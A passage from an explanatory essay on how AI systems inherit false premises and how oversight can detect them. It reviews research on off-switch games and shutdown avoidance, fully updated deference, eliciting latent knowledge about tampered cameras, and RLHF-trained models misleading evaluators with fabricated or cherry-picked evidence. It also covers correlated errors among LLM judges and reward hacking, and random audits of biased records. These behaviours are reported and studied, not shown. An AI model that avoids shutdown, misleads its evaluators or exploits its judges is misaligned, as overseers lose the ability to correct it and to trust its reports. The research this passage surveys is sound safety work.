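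In 5 percent of cases, the robot is faulty and the person it meets loses 50 points. These cases lower the average by 2.5 points, and since no outcome is worth more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever people do. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot can choose whether to obey it. The robot is uncertain about the person but not about its own code, so it doesn't treat the order to stop as evidence of a fault.

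Carey then hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to, so people can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores them. Working robots earn 1 point and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This override does not depend on the robot's beliefs about people, but it can still fail if the robot finds a way to avoid situations where people would order it to shut down. Giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it expected from carrying on didn't reliably prevent this. In one version, the robot accepted shutdown because avoiding it carried a small penalty, and in another it avoided shutdown for a small benefit.

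Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. A short program is much easier to check than an entire theory of what people want. The system must also have no reason to damage or bypass the module, even when it is wrong about what people want. Carey leaves open how to ensure that.

Another reply is to have the robot consider a broader set of things the person might want. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that learn from a person's orders and may override them. If the robot's model is right and the person sometimes errs, the robot does better than one that always obeys. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a cleaning robot's model might include dust and electricity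 bills but not noise. When its owner tells it to stop vacuuming at midnight, the order looks like a mistake to the robot.

Irrelevant features did much less harm. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than they needed to at first, but in the long run they did as well as robots with the right model. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, a ten-order trial improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the long-run results of the others.

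The test detects only errors that make the orders look strange, and Carey describes an error that would pass it. Suppose a robot's software treats two different actions, a good one and a bad one, as the same action. The person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts the orders perfectly. After the trial, though, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is "shut down", the robot will never shut down.

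### Does deference last?

Even a robot that starts out suitably unsure may not stay that way. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CHAI, the Berkeley research centre of Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game. Its example is an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about their favourite colour. The AI would listen carefully to people about the colour but would not treat their horror at the paperclips as a reason to stop.

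MIRI's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that a system has a reason to defer to people only while they know something about its goal that it does not. Once it has learned all it can by observing them, it gains nothing by deferring, as in the table's last row. A system that foresees this may prefer to avoid being switched off now, so that it can keep learning and then act on what it has learned.

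If the system considered the true goal and learned it correctly, this may be acceptable, because shutting the system down would then make people worse off. If the designers left the true goal out, the system becomes sure of a wrong one just when people have most reason to stop it. Defenders of the approach reply that the problem is the prior rather than deference, and that the remedy is a prior broad enough to include the true goal.

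That reply is right about where the fault lies, but the remedy is difficult. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers must use shortcuts, any of which may leave something out. Considering a wider range of possibilities also does not by itself solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If two opposite goals predict the same behaviour, observing it does not change the prior odds between them, as with the loaded coin and the forgetful clerk. Uncertainty about what people want is most useful early on, while a system still has much to learn from them and the person at the switch can tell a good action from a bad one.

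### Training a system to report what people would believe

The person overseeing a system often can't tell whether it is doing what they want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A second program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks good whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract it.

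The natural approach is to train the model on people's answers to questions. Suppose people watch footage of 1,000 scenes and label each by whether a painting is still in a vault. In 950 the footage is genuine, and in 50 a thief has taken the painting and replaced the footage with an old recording, which nobody notices. A model that reports what is in the vault matches 950 labels, while one that reports what a person watching the footage would believe matches all 1,000, so training favours the second.

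Better labels remove this advantage but don't reverse it. If people discard the 50 scenes, both models match every remaining label. As *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, training then does not favor the truth over what the questioner thinks is the truth. The two would differ only on later scenes that fool people, for which nobody has a correct label. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It presents many possible approaches but treats the problem as open.

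One hope is that a capable model will outperform teachers who make mistakes. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a weak model in place of the human teacher. They trained GPT-4-class students on labels from much weaker models, some at the level of GPT-2, and measured how much each student closed the gap between its weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the strong model trained on correct labels 90 and the student 75, the student has closed half the gap.

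On standard language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student, ordinary training closed about a quarter of the gap. Rewarding the student for keeping its confident answers when they differed from the teacher's raised this to nearly 80 percent. That method relies on the student being right when it is confident, so it could just as easily protect a falsehood absorbed in pretraining. Results were also much poorer for reward models, where ordinary training closed only about a tenth of the gap.

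Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur later helped explain when the method works. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), they proved for a simple class of prediction problems that the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with the teacher's labels. A student that reproduces the labels perfectly does no better than the teacher. As with errors in training text, a student may ignore scattered mistakes but learn a consistent one, such as trusting confident answers. Burns and colleagues warned that future models might imitate human errors more readily than their own models had imitated a weak model's errors.

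*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found such a failure in question-answering and programming models trained with an imperfect reward based on human judgement. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, the trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. Human evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but the answers were correct hardly more often.

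The researchers also tried a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators often marked them "unsure".

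## Can a system's outputs reveal that its premises are false?

Evaluators who see only a model's answers can approve wrong ones, especially if training has made those answers more persuasive. They can find errors by asking further questions, looking for contradictions or comparing the answers of several models. But some false premises escape all of these methods, because a system trained on distorted records of one world can be identical to one trained on accurate records of another.

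### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a company trains a system on a manager's judgments of past job applicants. A hundred applicants from one school submitted equally good forms. In World A, 40 of them are suitable and the manager judges everyone correctly. In World B, 80 are suitable, but the manager distrusts the school and marks half of the suitable ones as unsuitable. The company's files look the same in both worlds, with 40 applicants marked suitable and 60 marked unsuitable.

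| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are suitable | 40 | 80 |
| Applicants recorded as suitable | 40 | 40 |
| Rule with the fewest errors on the records | Reject all 100 | Reject all 100 |
| Accuracy in a held-out test | 60% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 20% |

The manager's bias makes the best-fitting rule reject suitable applicants, much as missed diagnoses made the clinic's rule miss ill patients. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes the same effect and gives a biased hiring manager as an example.

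A training procedure takes in records and some random choices, such as a network's starting values. If both are the same in the two worlds, the procedure produces the same system, which gives the same answer to every question. A test that uses only those answers must then return the same verdict in both worlds. A verdict that the premises are true is wrong in World B, and a verdict that they are false is wrong in World A. This limit still applies when the records vary by chance. If both worlds generate records with the same probabilities, a test that catches the false premises in 95 percent of trials in World B will raise a false alarm in 95 percent of trials in World A.

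This two-worlds argument assumes that the records from both worlds look the same to the system, but real distortions often leave traces. If the manager was fairer on Mondays and the files are dated, World A is plausible only if there is some odd reason why better applicants came in on Mondays. The argument also assumes that the checker knows nothing else about the applicants. If a rival firm hired 50 people from the school and 40 did well, World A becomes hard to believe. Finally, the argument assumes that the system only answers questions. A company that hired some of the rejected applicants at random would soon learn which world it was in, though the evidence would come from the applicants rather than the system.

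A checker can sometimes rule out a world by assuming something about how the records went wrong. *How to be fair?* (2024) considers worlds in which two groups have the same true share of positive labels before biased labelling changes some of them. It proves exactly which of these worlds could have produced a given set of records. Of its two example datasets, one could have come from such a world and the other probably did not. These conclusions depend on the assumption about the labelling, which a checker cannot confirm from the records.

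A system's outputs can reveal that its premises are false when they contradict each other, because they cannot all be true. They can also do so when they contradict something the checker knows independently.

### Asthma in the pneumonia records

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Doctors' independent knowledge exposed a false premise in its models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described the episode and repeated the analysis with newer methods.

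Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about each patient. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

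The rule was true of the records, in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients. This was because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk. The false premise was that recorded deaths show how dangerous it would be to send each patient home.

The records could not expose this because two explanations fit the same deaths. Suppose that 6 of every 100 patients with asthma died, compared with 11 of every 100 others. Asthma might protect people, in which case 6 in 100 would have died at home too. Or 25 in 100 might have died at home, and intensive care saved 19 of them. A system that used the records to decide whom to admit would be harmless in the first case and deadly in the second.

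Testing on held-out patients did not reveal the model's error of treating asthma as protective. Caruana and colleagues trained on records from 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others, and five methods had AUCs between 0.843 and 0.858. Like those in the training data, the test patients with asthma had received intensive care, so a model gained accuracy by treating asthma as protective. Correcting the error would probably have lowered its score.

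The highest-scoring model was designed for people to read. It starts from a baseline risk, adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the patient and for ten pairs of facts, and converts the total into a probability. Doctors can see each amount on a graph. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but left that for further investigation. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 AAAS conference abstract, the readable model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

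The heart rate graph also exposed a distortion in the data. It had a strange shape, and when the researchers looked into it, they found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the data had apparently entered zero for every patient in the normal range.

The two-worlds argument also applies to readable models. Anyone could have found the asthma effect in an unreadable model by entering two patients who differed only in having asthma. With the graph, doctors did not need to think of that comparison, but they recognised the error because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other graphs were harder to interpret. Predicted risk jumps at about age 86, which could be because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting the graphs as causal and say that such questions need further analysis.

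The original project decided against testing neural networks on patients because, although the researchers knew how to correct the asthma error, they did not know what similar errors the networks contained. For example, pregnant women might also have survived because of aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to recommend sending them home.

Whether the premise is false depends on what the model is for. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana notes that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients normally get, and patients with asthma do die less often under that care.

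### Contradictions and consistent errors

Doctors cannot check every claim a system makes, so it would help to find errors without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) does this with pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model accepts both, it has made an error, and a checker can be sure of that without doing any arithmetic. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error.

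The method misses what the paper calls a flip, in which a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. Because a flip is consistent, a checker who doesn't know which statement is true can't tell it from a correct answer.

In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement, so the checker can certify these shared errors from the contradictions alone. The other 4 are flips, which the checker cannot distinguish from agreement on the truth. The true rate of shared error is 10 percent, and the certified minimum, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is 6 percent.

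Extending the example shows that the shared error rate can be far above the floor. Suppose that on 80 more pairs both models accept only the true statement, and that on the last 10 they accept no statement in common. The checker sees 6 double contradictions and 84 pairs on which the models accept the same single statement. If all 84 statements are true, the shared error rate is 6 percent, and if all are false, it is 90 percent. Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts without labels cannot narrow this range. As in the two-worlds argument, if we swap which statement in a pair is true, a correct answer becomes a flip but the verdicts stay the same.

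They tested the floor on 15 openly available models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. It certified between 71 and 98 percent of the errors shared by two models' outputs, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "yes" too readily, which leads them to accept both statements. When the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" to remove this tendency, the floor certified only 30 to 78 percent.

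The check therefore works best on models that answer inconsistently. Training a model to answer such pairs consistently will reduce contradictions, but nearly all the remaining errors will be flips. A coherent falsehood also produces flips. For example, a model that has fully learned the false rule for brackets will accept that 3 × (2x + 5) equals 6x + 5 and reject 6x + 15, so no pair of this kind will reveal the error.

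Asking a wider range of questions may reveal more false premises. The model trained on a false law of gravity used the law in calculations but rejected it when asked to criticise it. A checker could notice that conflict without knowing any physics and conclude that one of the answers was wrong, though not which one. The questions must also be written carefully, because if a checker mistakenly treats two true statements as contradictory, a model that correctly accepts both will appear to contradict itself.

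### When two models agree

Another common check is to ask a second model. If the answers differ, a person can investigate. If they match, either both are right or both contain the same error.

Suppose the first model wrongly accepts a share p1 of false claims and the second a share p2. The share of false claims that both accept is

p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one model's mistakes say nothing about the other's, and it rises as the models increasingly make their mistakes on the same claims. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. Take error rates of 10 percent and 5 percent, and 1,000 false claims.

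| Correlation ρ | False claims that both models accept | Share of the better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 51% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 50 | None |

If the two models' errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of false claims get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 percent do, even though each model is as accurate as before.

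Correlations near 0.3 are realistic. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, once they had corrected for the "yes" habit, models' errors had an average correlation of 0.25, and two models both accepted 13.3 percent of false claims. The risk of relying on agreement depends on the subject. On simple statements of fact, fewer than 3 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false. On three harder sets, covering reading comprehension, inference from short texts and film reviews, the typical figure ranged from 8 to 37 percent.

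Gorbett and colleagues used probes of models' internal activity to test whether choosing a second model from a different family reduces shared errors. With one type of probe, it reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly. Correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. The benefit of using a different family can therefore be lost if the second model is less accurate.

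### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of shared mistakes, covering over 350 models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

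Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. Even after the researchers allowed for these similarities, pairs of more accurate models shared more of their mistakes. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between them.

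The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally tempting. But exam writers often include an option that catches people who half understand the subject, and two students who had never met would both choose it. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models inherited in common. The cause makes little difference to someone using one model to check another, because the checker approves the wrong answer either way.

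Voting among models may not correct an error that many of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On a typical question, 87 percent of the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent.

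Majority voting did help, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not. The average model scored about 75 percent, and the majority beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained a lot by polling them all. But shared errors limited the gain. If 15 models with that average accuracy had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

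The paper also reports that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time, so the figure is almost no evidence of collective knowledge.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the shared failures. Several of the hardest questions depended on a document the models never received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". A faulty question can make several models look wrong together, which inflates the measured correlation between their errors.

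The headline figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) makes the evidence from forecasting look stronger than it is. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and reports that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The same outcome is subtracted from all three forecasts, so the errors would be correlated even if the forecasts were unrelated. For example, if half the events happened, and two forecasters ignored the questions and independently picked numbers that varied around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. Spiro's finding that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average,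 is more informative.

A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently, because repeating a question averages out its random errors but not its systematic ones. Developers often ask a model the same question many times and treat a repeated answer as reliable. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected, with 50 answers for each question in a run. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in about three quarters of cases. In 48 percent of those cases, the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated its answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

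Ding then checked whether three of Anthropic's Claude models also made GPT-4.1's confident mistakes. The comparison accounted for each model's tendency to favour certain option letters.

| Claude model | Questions it and GPT-4.1 both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The first two differences are too large to attribute to chance, but the third is not. With so few questions, the evidence is only suggestive, and some of the GPQA questions seem to have wrong answer keys. Still, it points in the same direction as the larger surveys.

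### What a panel of judges cannot show

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade other models or supply the rewards for training them. If a judge and the model it grades make the same mistakes, the grades will be too high. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and marks any answer that matches its own as correct. A weaker model is right on 60 questions, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both get 15 questions wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those, the weaker model scores 64 (55 + 9) instead of 60.

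The judge would underrate a stronger model. If the model is right on 90 questions and the judge is also right on 75 of them, both are wrong on 5. Even if they give the same wrong answer on 3 of those 5, the model scores 78 instead of 90. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

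Using several judges is a natural response, and the disagreement between them might seem to show how far to trust their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it cannot reveal an error common to all of them. They treat each judge's score for an answer as a sum:

score = quality of the answer + the judge's general leniency + error

Suppose three equally lenient judges give a confident answer 9, 8 and 7 points, and a cautious one 4, 5 and 6. Perhaps the answers deserve 8 and 5, and the judges differ only by a point either way. Or perhaps the answers deserve 6 and 7, and the judges differ by the same amounts but also all overrate confidence by 2 points and underrate caution by 2. Both explanations produce the same six scores, but the confident answer is better only under the first.

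If we subtract any amount from an answer's quality and add it to every judge's error, the scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that we need either an external anchor or a further assumption about the structure of the errors to tell the explanations apart. This is the two-worlds argument applied to judges' scores instead of records.

Adding judges does reduce the errors that differ between them. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses a standard formula for how much. If k judges have biases with correlation ρ, their average removes bias as well as

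k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges would.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 12 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

If the judges' biases have a correlation of 0.9, averaging twelve judges reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, and no number of judges can do better than 1.11. Averaging twelve judges does reduce the random variation from one judgement to the next, to 0.29 of a single judge's. The panel's verdicts therefore become much steadier but stay almost as biased as before, like an estimate from a larger sample of faulty records. The formula also leaves out any bias that every available judge holds in full, which averaging doesn't reduce at all.

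Real panels seem to lie between these extremes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading models, acting as judges, carried about as much independent information as two. If the formula applied to that panel, the correlation would be about 0.44.

Shared errors do more damage when someone searches for high scores. Suppose a model writes K answers and a panel picks the one it rates highest. The winner may be the best answer, or it may be the one that most exploits the judges' shared weaknesses. Under certain assumptions about the errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that the panel overrates its chosen answer, apart from any constant leniency, by at most

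√(2v log K)

on average, where v measures the spread of errors in the panel's average score. With v equal to 1, the limit is 1.2 points for two answers and 2.6 points for 32. Adding judges lowers v, but only down to the part they share.

Even so, panels can be worth using. Afrin and Shihab tested one on school mathematics problems with known answers. The panel of five judges picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and it overrated its choices less. Averaging the judges' scores worked about as well as any more complex way of combining them. The test used one small model that solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the size of the gain may differ in other settings.

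### What outputs can still show

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question is weak evidence that the answer is correct. In all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping as soon as a model's answers had settled on one option used 60 percent fewer samples on average, with no increase in errors.

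Changing how a question looks can reveal that an answer depends on something irrelevant. Ding put the answer options to 48 GPQA questions in different orders. GPT-4.1 mini chose the same answer in every order on only 35 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56 percent. Both models tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained. Someone who knew no science could use this test to discover that many of the confident answers had little to do with the subject matter.

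These successes don't conflict with the two-worlds argument, because they depend on an assumption about how errors behave. Agreement is evidence of truth when right answers match and wrong ones vary, as they did for the models trained on random errors in mathematics. If a model has absorbed a coherent falsehood, its wrong answers match too. Ding needed an answer key to measure how well agreement predicted correctness, and anyone who applies the result to new questions assumes that errors there behave the same way.

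Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models both accepted. It used more than the models' outputs, since it also read their internal activity and learned from claims that people had already labelled true or false. On subjects it had trained on, its AUC was 0.82 with one type of probe. On one set of simple factual statements, checking the 10 percent of agreed claims that it rated most suspicious would have caught 78 percent of the shared errors.

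A detector that used the internal activity of only the better of the two models did slightly better than one that used both. Probes trained simply to recognise true statements did better still, with an AUC of 0.90. Shared errors seem to have no distinctive signature, so the best way to find them was to detect truth more accurately.

A simpler score needed no labels beyond those used to fit the probes. It ranked the claims both probes accepted by how close either probe came to rejecting them, and had an AUC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe. This works if a model's internal activity is less decisive when the model is wrong. The score may miss a falsehood that the model has learned as thoroughly as a truth.

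On subjects the detector had not trained on, its average AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, which is still better than chance. But with one type of probe, it did worse than chance in 67 of 428 combinations of model and subject. In those cases, a person who followed its ranking would have tended to check sound claims before shared errors.

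## What evidence from outside the system can expose and correct the error?

A detector that ranks claims by how suspicious they look can give a checker the wrong priorities. Checking cases at random avoids this, because a random sample tends to contain errors in proportion to how common they are, whether or not anyone suspected them. In a random audit, an organisation picks cases at random, measures each one again with a trusted method from outside the system, and counts how many of the records or predictions were wrong.

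### What 385 random cases can show

To estimate an error rate p to within a chosen margin, with 95 percent confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

cases. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so a margin of 5 percentage points never takes more than 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 cases. The size of the training set does not appear in the formula, so 385 cases are enough whether the system learned from ten thousand records or ten billion. If 77 of them turn out to be wrong, the error rate is 20 percent, give or take 4 points. A margin of 1 point could take 9,604 cases.

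An audit also costs more when the condition is rare. At the clinic whose doctors miss 30 percent of the ill patients in one group, if one patient in ten in that group is ill, an audit of 385 patients would include only about 38 ill ones. Its estimate of the share that doctors miss could then be off by 14 points either way. To include 385 ill patients, the clinic would have to test about 3,850 people, which at 200 dollars a test would raise the cost from 77,000 dollars to 770,000.

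The audit also depends on measuring everyone the lottery picks. Suppose 77 of 385 records are wrong, but half of the people with wrong records never come in for the test, while everyone else does. The auditor then finds about 38 errors among 346 people and reports an error rate of 11 percent instead of 20. This kind of selective response helped make the vaccine surveys wrong.

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook audits the labellers who decide whether posts are bullying. An expert in the company's written policy judges some of the same posts, and the team treats the expert's verdict as the truth. Comparing error rates between groups of users isn't enough, because those rates also depend on how many easy posts each group writes. A group that often posts "Happy birthday!" can have a low rate of wrongful removals even if labellers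 treat its borderline posts harshly.

Instead, the team estimates how likely a post must be to break the bullying policy before labellers remove it. It borrows a model from psychology in which each post gives the labeller a signal, posts that break the policy give stronger signals on average, and the labeller removes every post whose signal is above some threshold. Suppose 20 percent of each of two groups' posts break the policy. Labellers wrongly remove 2.3 percent of group A's acceptable posts and miss 15.9 percent of its bullying posts. For group B, they wrongly remove 15.9 percent and miss 2.3 percent. The model implies that labellers remove a post from group A once it is about 53 percent likely to be bullying, but a post from group B once it is 5 percent likely.

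These estimates assume that the signals from acceptable and unacceptable posts form two bell curves of equal width. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates would be wrong if ambiguous posts formed a third cluster. The method also depends on the expert, because an expert who shares the labellers' prejudice against group B will judge many of their wrongful removals to be correct.

### When the trusted measurement has the same bias

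The harm from a faulty outside check depends on whether it makes the same errors as the records. Suppose 100 patients are ill, doctors recorded 70 of them as ill, and the clinic audits the records with a second test that never flags a healthy patient.

| Second test | Ill patients it finds | Of those, recorded by doctors | Share that doctors appear to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 70 | 30% |
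| Misses 20 patients at random | 80 | 56 | 30% |
| Misses 20 patients whom doctors also missed | 80 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Misses the same 30 patients as the doctors | 70 | 70 | 0% |

A test that misses one patient in five at random still correctly measures how often the doctors miss the disease. But if the test misses the same mild cases as the doctors, their records look better than they are, and in the extreme case they look perfect.

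Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from several measurements even when none of them is perfect. Guerdan and colleagues list latent class analysis as one such method. It assumes that, among cases with the same true condition, the measurements err independently of each other, which is false if they all miss mild cases.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend training a model on one outcome and checking it against others, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness. A child welfare agency, for instance, may know whether it confirmed an allegation, whether anyone reported the family again, and whether the child went to hospital. Hospital records are probably the most useful check on the agency's judgement because different people create them, though they would still miss injuries that no doctor saw.

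### Learning from judges who receive similar cases

An audit can only recheck what happened. The pneumonia model's records of deaths were correct, but checking them would not have shown how patients with asthma would have fared at home. Similarly, courts cannot observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Few courts would release defendants by lottery to collect the missing data, but some assign cases to judges almost at random. These judges see similar defendants, yet some release more of them than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in a method called contraction.

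Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 commit a crime or miss their court date. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they know, and use an algorithm's scores to remove the 20 riskiest. If 7 of the remaining 70 offended or missed court, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, so it works even if judges notice things that aren't in the algorithm's data.

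Contraction cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. In the example, it doesn't test the algorithm entirely on its own, because the lenient judge had already jailed 10 people whom the algorithm might have released. It also depends on the judges having similar caseloads. If the lenient judge mostly sat on days with petty cases, the algorithm would look better than it is.

Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Project Could Help Judges to Cut Crime* (2017) reports that a study led by Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University concluded that algorithmic predictions could help judges reduce crime by up to 25 percent in certain situations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, notes that judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, and that stricter judges did not prioritise the riskiest people when they jailed more defendants. Even a model trained to copy the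 judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, probably because it averages out their inconsistency, though it would keep any systematic error they share.

Other studies support the view that many judges make avoidable mistakes, but not that all do. Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that at least 32 percent of judges made decisions inconsistent with the best use of the information they had. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that in another American city, most judges did no better than the algorithm whose recommendations they could override, but a small fraction did better.

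Some outcomes remain unknown even when a judge is given a risk score in some cases and not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a judge's decisions with and without the score. The score's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions in both conditions. But whenever the judge required cash bail, nobody could observe what the defendant would have done if released on a signature alone.

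The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull use differences between judges to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone. Suppose three judges with similar caseloads release 70, 80 and 90 percent of defendants, and that 14, 16 and 18 percent of those they release go on to offend or miss court. Extending this straight-line trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 20 percent. That figure assumes the trend stays straight above 90 percent. Without that assumption, the records give only a range, as with the bank's loans, here from about 16 to 26 percent.

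With such estimates for each race, researchers can measure how much of the gap in release rates remains between defendants who pose the same risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that about two thirds of the gap between White and Black defendants in New York City remained. They had used the same approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021) to show that two algorithms discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race in its training data. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), also by them, traces this discrimination to inputs that differ systematically by race among people who would behave the same way if released. Removing those differences eliminated the discrimination and made the predictions more accurate.

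Comparing judges corrects for who gets released but not for how officials record what happens next. If arrests count as misconduct and police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same act, the estimates will overstate the risk those defendants pose. The method also can't account for some defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the law may make some people ineligible for bail, so even the most lenient judge could not release them. Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes statistically, but every method for doing so rests on unverifiable assumptions, according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026).

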